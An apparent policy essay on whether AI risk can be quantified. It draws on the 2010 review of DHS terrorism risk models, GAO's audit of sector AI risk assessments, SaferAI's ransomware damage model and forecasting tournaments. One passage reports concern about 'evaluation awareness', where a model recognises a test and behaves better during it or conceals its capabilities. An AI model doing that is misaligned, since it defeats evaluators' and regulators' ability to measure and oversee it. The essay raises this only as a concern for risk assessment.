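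The idea has a precedent. Under a federal terrorism insurance program, the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. The Atlanta exercise covered only losses, which insurers can estimate because they know which buildings and workers they cover. Under the proposal, underwriters would also estimate the probability of the attack, which was the weakest number in the DHS models too. Separating the people who write the scenarios from the people who price them is a sensible safeguard, but it does not give the underwriters any attacks to learn from.

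### Tests that people and AI systems adapt to

The committee's point about adaptive adversaries applies almost unchanged to people who misuse AI. Most current risk models, according to Jackson and colleagues, describe one likely attack against one assumed defense. Modelers could include each side's responses, but every response adds quantities to estimate. They could also update simple models often, although workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

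AI developers can also adapt. If a benchmark score triggers regulation, a company has a reason to influence the score. The AI system itself may respond to the test too. Workshop participants listed "evaluation awareness," a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it, among their concerns about benchmark data. Unlike a levee, a model that recognizes a test could behave better during it than in ordinary use, or conceal what it can do.

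Even an honest result about AI goes out of date quickly, whereas a river gauge record from 2024 is still useful to a flood analyst. Carpenter and colleagues discuss a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. AI models have improved greatly since then, so the result is poor evidence about current ones.

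Adaptation by AI systems is easier to study than adaptation by terrorists, though. DHS could not run experiments on a terrorist group, but developers and outside testers can run the same AI model thousands of times, change one condition at a time, and examine its internal workings for signs that it has noticed the test. Such testing helps much less with misuse, where the analyst still has to predict what people will want and attempt.

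### Chains of judgement

Modelers who estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks often break an attack into steps and ask specialists how likely each one is to succeed. Jackson and colleagues point out that most models treat the steps as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success. The attack succeeds about 6 percent of the time if the steps are independent, but 50 percent of the time if one underlying skill decides all four.

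Estimating the links between steps soon becomes impractical as steps are added. Five steps have 10 pairs that might be related, ten steps have 45, and the 17 steps of the bioterrorism assessment have 136.

Sometimes analysts do not even know how the parts of a risk model combine. Barrett and Baum considered four kinds of safety measure that designers could build into an AI before it starts improving itself. They could not tell whether one working measure would be enough or whether all four were necessary, so they marked that part of their diagram "AND/OR?" If each measure has an independent 20 percent chance of failing, safety fails 0.2 percent of the time if one working measure is enough and 59 percent of the time if all four are necessary. Estimating the 20 percent more carefully would do little to show which case applies.

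For extinction, forecasters mostly skip the steps and estimate the final probability directly. Narayanan and Kapoor examine a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, where participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster," a forecaster with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less.

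The two medians differ by a factor of eight, which is no worse than the uncertainty the 2010 committee accepted in mature assessments of natural hazards. So disagreement on this scale does not by itself make the numbers useless. But these forecasters have no equivalent of the later floods that show flood analysts whose estimate was closer.

It is hard to tell from a track record whether a forecaster is accurate about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would score better under a common scoring rule.

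That number depends on their setup, in which the two forecasters answer different questions, mostly about fairly likely events. If both answered the same questions, all about events less than 1 percent likely, a rough calculation suggests that about a thousand questions would be enough. Tournament organizers could therefore test forecasters on rare events much better than the example implies, but they still could not show that skill at forecasting, say, rare financial events transfers to AI.

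Some modelers now use AI models in place of scarce human experts because the models are cheaper. Jackson and colleagues cite work in which the results correlated well with human estimates, but those estimates are themselves untested, so the agreement is weak support. Asking AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI systems is also circular.

Judgement still has value. Analysts have long used structured elicitation in nuclear safety, and the 2010 committee did not reject it. If a sensitivity analysis shows that an input barely affects the answer, an error in that input matters less. Such tests can reveal when small changes to the inputs would change a model's answer, but a model that passes them can still be wrong.

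### Whether untested scores should drive decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor object partly on grounds of political legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. If it stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, people who would have benefited from those models lose out, and a forecaster's hunch is a weak justification for that. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts in academic work, and they think the forecasts may help private companies.

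But a government that does nothing is also making a choice, and it may impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Evidence too weak to support an estimate of 10 percent is also too weak to support one of 0.01 percent. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can show a model of AI catastrophe is valid without observing the outcomes it is meant to help avoid. A strict rule against unvalidated scores would therefore rule out risk models for the events that people most want to prevent.

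The premise is easier to defend if it varies with the decision being made. As Jackson and colleagues argue, a rough model may be good enough for choosing which safeguards to study first, even if its estimate of total damage is badly off. Deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release requires a much better model, because an underestimate could be disastrous and a model that leaves out scenarios will tend to underestimate. The 2010 committee's warning therefore applies most strongly to using a single score as the only basis for deciding whether a company may release an AI system.

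### A classified benchmark

Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, provides for a classified benchmark of the cyber capabilities of AI models. Such a benchmark rates capability, not risk. It can help show what an attacker could do with a model, but not how many attackers will have access to it, how good their targets' defenses are, or how much damage would follow. Two models with the same score could pose very different risks if only vetted customers can use one and anyone can download the other.

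The benchmark is easier to defend against the committee's main criticism because testers can check whether a model breaks into a practice network, and other testers can repeat the attempt. Nobody could run such a test on the probability that a terrorist group would choose anthrax. The criticism applies again if officials treat the score as a measure of danger, because they would then be assuming values for threat, vulnerability and consequence.

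Secrecy conflicts more directly with the committee's demands for documentation and outside review, but a government has good security reasons not to publish a test of hacking ability. The tasks could teach attackers useful methods or reveal which weaknesses the government worries about. Developers could also train their models on the answers, which would make the scores meaningless.

The committee had already planned for secret models by recommending reviewers with security clearances. Cleared experts from outside the agencies that run the benchmark could check whether its tasks resemble real attacks, whether repeated runs give the same score, and whether a small change in the test moves a model across an important threshold. They would also need the benchmark's software and input data. DHS did not give BARDA such materials for the bioterrorism assessment.

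## The case for quantifying AI risk despite the review

The 2010 committee told DHS to document and test its risk models and not to use any that failed outside review, but it did not tell the department to stop estimating risk. People who want numbers for AI risk can accept nearly everything in the review and still argue that agencies should produce them, because agencies without numbers usually rely on unwritten estimates instead.

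### Judgements that nobody can inspect

Suppose a regulator could require a safeguard that costs $20 million a year and would reliably prevent an AI-assisted attack costing $2 billion. The regulator declines because the attack is "unlikely." If cost is the only consideration, the regulator is treating the chance of an attack as less than 1 percent a year. A critic who also calls the attack "unlikely" but means 5 percent a year may not notice that the two of them disagree.

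A verbal rating of this kind works like a prior, the probability someone assigns before seeing new evidence. Once the prior is written as a number, other people can check whether it changes as it should. Say an official puts the chance that a criminal group is planning such an attack at 5 percent, then receives an intelligence report that would be four times as likely if the group were planning one. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, or about 17 percent. If the official had only said "low," the rating could have stayed the same and nobody would have known whether that was a mistake.

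The calculation does not settle who is right, because an official who started at 1 percent would end at about 4 percent after the same report, and "four times as likely" is also a judgement. When evidence is scarce, the answer depends mostly on the starting point. Numbers can also make a guess look better than it is, as the four-digit vulnerability index for Chicago did. The calculation is therefore a good argument for writing down rough ranges and the reasons for them, but not for a precise score.

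### What the 2024 audit asked for

Federal agencies have struggled to produce even rough estimates for AI. In October 2023 an executive order gave nine agencies 90 days to assess AI risks to the critical infrastructure they oversee, such as water, energy and banking. They sent DHS 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) checked all of them for six activities drawn from federal guidance:

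| Activity | Fully done | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 did so partly |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 did so partly, 1 not at all; only 1 gave likelihoods |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and magnitude of harm |
| Identify safeguards | 16 | 1 did not |
| Match safeguards to risks | 0 | 7 did so partly, 10 not at all |

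The agencies blamed the deadline and the lack of data. DHS's instructions were also at fault, because its template had not covered likelihoods, levels of risk or which safeguards matched which risks. In a new template in August 2024, DHS suggested percentages or rankings but still did not fully cover likelihood. GAO told DHS to fix the guidance quickly and share it with all nine agencies.

DHS agreed with GAO's recommendation and expected to finish by March 31, 2025. As of February 2026, GAO still listed it as open, with an estimated completion date of March 31, 2027. DHS said a March 2025 executive order had paused the infrastructure security policy behind this work while the government reviewed it.

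GAO checked whether the assessments contained likelihoods, but not whether those likelihoods were sound, so an agency could have satisfied it with a guess. The 2010 committee objected instead that DHS had many probabilities for terrorist attacks but had not tested them. An agency could meet both demands, but one that rushed to add likelihoods would be repeating what the committee criticized.

GAO also thought that agencies had failed to match safeguards to risks partly because they had not evaluated the level of risk. This explanation is only partly convincing, because an agency can work out that manual controls would protect a water plant from a faulty AI system without knowing how often the system will fail. But it does need to know how likely a failure is to decide which safeguards to pay for first.

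### From a scenario to a distribution of harm

The most detailed current proposal for producing such likelihoods comes from SaferAI, a research organization. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Modelers combine types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 combinations for cyberattacks, and keep a small set of plausible and important ones.
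2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers (N), the attempts each makes per year (A), the probability that an attempt succeeds (P) and the damage from a success (D). P is itself a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and spreading through it.
3. Estimate all of these without AI, using incident reports, surveys and a specialist's review.
4. Choose benchmarks that bear on each part, rank their tasks by difficulty and select about five tasks from each.
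5. Ask experts what each value would be if a given task were the hardest that an AI model could reliably solve. Experts give a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. They discuss their answers as a group and then revise them individually.
6. Have a computer draw a value for every part from the experts' ranges, multiply them, and repeat this many times.

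Each draw gives a yearly harm of N × A × P × D. The distribution of these values can support statements such as "there is a 10 percent chance that damage will exceed $1 billion a year."

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The scenario covers gangs of about ten people who exploit software flaws to break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, then steal and encrypt their data.

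Estimating the number of gangs, for example, required a lot of judgement. The modelers assumed that eight ransomware services had 700 affiliates, that 200 of these were organized gangs, and that 40 percent of the gangs attacked companies of this size. Of those, they kept the 40 percent that use both theft and encryption, and then the 29 percent of the remainder that get in through software flaws. That left about 10 gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

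They had three estimates of the number of attempts per gang each year, 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. The two higher estimates relied on the assumption that about 10 percent of attempts succeed, so the estimate of attempts was not independent of the estimate of success. About 30 percent of victims pay a ransom, and the average payment is $550,000, which comes to an average of $165,000 across all victims. They added $650,000 in recovery costs to this average to estimate damage.

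The table compares this baseline with the most likely values for criminals who have full access to the best AI of late 2025. The modelers got the AI-assisted values by having an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five cybersecurity specialists.

| Part | Without AI | With AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% (the most likely values for each step, multiplied) |
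| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million |
| Yearly damage, by simple multiplication | $102 million | About $260 million |

In the sixth step's simulation, the distribution for AI-assisted attacks peaks at $103 million, well below $260 million, with a 5 percent chance of less than $9 million and a 5 percent chance of more than $1.7 billion. The peak is lower because the experts' ranges were lopsided. For the first break-in, for example, the most likely chance of success was 66 percent, but the low end was 18 percent. The chain has nine uncertain steps, so most draws include a few low values that pull the product down, while a few draws produce very large losses.

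The $103 million peak and the $102 million baseline are different kinds of estimate, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that AI makes no difference. Murray and colleagues instead compared averages with averages and found that AI raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

The range is wide even for risk analysis. It runs from about a twelfth of the peak to about 17 times the peak, whereas a factor of 3 to 10 is common for natural hazards. It reflects only the experts' uncertainty about the inputs, not the possibility that the risk model has the wrong structure. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and AI models have improved greatly since they did the work.

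### What the modelers have tested

Murray and colleagues tested their review process by secretly altering three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario and sending it to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. The modelers had raised their estimate of the chance that attackers manage to run their software on the victim's machines from 50 percent to 85 percent, and the expert suggested 60 percent. This is some evidence that a specialist will notice a large error. But the test used only one reviewer, who knew that some values might be false, and the original estimates could have been wrong too.

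They also compared the simulated experts with nine human experts, who estimated only the ransomware scenario. The two groups' probability estimates differed by 6 percent on average and never by more than 15 percent. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compounded, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. No human experts estimated AI's effect in the other eight scenarios.

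The human answers also had problems. One expert gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the model implied that AI reduces the damage. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts had given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the extreme losses and so lowered the average. Murray and colleagues published their surprising results and looked for the cause, whereas TRAM's developers may have adjusted their software to prevent such results.

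None of these tests compares the estimates of AI's effect with actual attacks. The closest check is of the baseline. If every ransomware affiliate earned as much per person as the modeled gangs, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, and one published estimate for 2024 is $813 million. This suggests the ransom figures are not wildly off, but it doesn't test the estimates of AI's effect.

The model also leaves out the adaptation that most worried the 2010 committee. It excludes defenders' responses on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. It does not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier crimes should attract more criminals. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this missing link and say the model probably underestimates total risk where rare, extreme losses matter most.

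### Broad bands, and what remains unsolved

In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a less precise alternative adapted from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear reactors and spacecraft. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors begin with the AI system rather than a list of familiar attacks. They examine its capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They then trace paths from these to possible harms, and backward from the harms to what would make them possible.

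Assessors place each harm in a likelihood band and a severity band, both wide enough to span orders of magnitude. The likelihood is the chance that a capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it if it does, times the chance that the misuse causes harm. Bands suit the evidence better than an estimate such as $103 million, because the ransomware range spans more than two orders of magnitude. Starting from the system should also catch some unprecedented dangers, which the SaferAI method tends to miss because it favors attacks that are already common. Murray and colleagues object that starting from the system can generate an overwhelming number of scenarios.

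Murray and Wisakanto both co-wrote the 2026 workshop paper, so its criticisms come from people who want this work to succeed. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should use "state of the art" risk modeling, but Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what that is. Traditional methods require a list of possible failures, which no one can compile for an AI system that people use for almost anything.

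It is also unclear which institutions should build the models, check them and keep them up to date, and how much they should publish. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation, with different levels of disclosure for different audiences.

### Whether anyone can check the estimates

Advocates of quantifying AI risk can answer the demand for validation better than DHS could in 2010. Researchers can test the same AI model repeatedly and run uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before such studies and then compare them with the results.

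But such experiments would mainly test the chance of success, which is only one of the four parts of the calculation. In the ransomware example, the plausible number of gangs ranges from 4 to 58 and the number of attempts from 71 to 588. Murray and colleagues found that all four parts contributed similarly to the uncertainty in total damage, so perfect knowledge of AI's abilities would still leave most of that uncertainty.

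Researchers could test the other parts against real attacks, and Murray and colleagues think security companies could see the largest predicted effects, such as a substantial rise in attacks per gang once AI can solve every task on a benchmark of real software flaws. They argue that a prediction of a tenfold rise in damage is much easier to refute than a prediction of a "significant" one.

This is right for a tenfold rise but doubtful for a doubling. According to survey figures that Murray and colleagues cite, the average ransom payment more than doubled in one recent year and fell by half in another. The average cost of recovery fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025. Changes of that size could easily hide a doubling caused by AI, or look like one. A distribution that runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion is also consistent with almost any outcome, so showing that it was wrong would take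 many years of data.

The critics' case is stronger for catastrophes. An uplift study might show whether AI helps a volunteer with some of the laboratory work behind a biological weapon, but not how many people want to build one. Murray and colleagues also concede that nobody can run a realistic study of an attack by a leading state's intelligence service. Analysts could eventually validate estimates for common crimes, as they do for floods, but for catastrophes they can validate only some of the steps, and the final probability will still rest on judgement.

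### Whether a rough number improves the decision

A rough estimate can be enough to choose between two safeguards because some of its errors affect both equally. In the ransomware scenario, the baseline chance of spreading through the network is 65 percent, and the baseline chance of encrypting the files is 80 percent. If one safeguard lowered the chance of spreading to 45 percent, it would cut expected damage by 31 percent. If another safeguard at the same cost lowered the chance of encryption to 60 percent, it would cut expected damage by 25 percent. The first safeguard would be better whether there was 1 gang or 40, because the number of gangs cancels out of the comparison.

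The answer still depends on what the attackers do next. Murray and colleagues mention the ransomware group Clop, which was known for both stealing and encrypting data but now increasingly only steals it. A safeguard against encryption would do little to stop such a group. An analyst who listed the steps without numbers might notice this sooner than one who compared 31 percent with 25 percent. That difference is also smaller than the errors in the inputs. Murray and colleagues have not tested whether people who see the numbers choose better than people who see only the steps.

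Numbers help most when the options differ greatly. If one safeguard would cut the damage by 5 percent and another by 50 percent, even poor estimates will probably rank them correctly, while a purely verbal comparison might not show the difference. Murray and colleagues make a similarly limited claim, that their results can help set priorities.

The cancellation does not work when officials compare ransomware with engineered pandemics, or decide whether an AI system is safe enough to release, because those decisions depend on the absolute size of the risk. Suppose a regulator prohibited any system expected to add more than $150 million a year to ransomware damage. Simple multiplication gives an increase of about $158 million, which is over the limit. Subtracting the baseline from the peak of the simulated distribution gives about $1 million. The human experts' answers would give a much larger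 increase than the simulated experts'. The decision would depend on which summary the regulator chose, and a single score would hide that choice.

For decisions like these, a structured comparison would be safer than a score. It would cover what the system can do, who could use it, which safeguards exist and how good the evidence is. RAND's 2024 assessment for DHS took much the same approach. Officials would still have to judge whether the danger is too great, so they should state roughly how likely they think the harm is and why.
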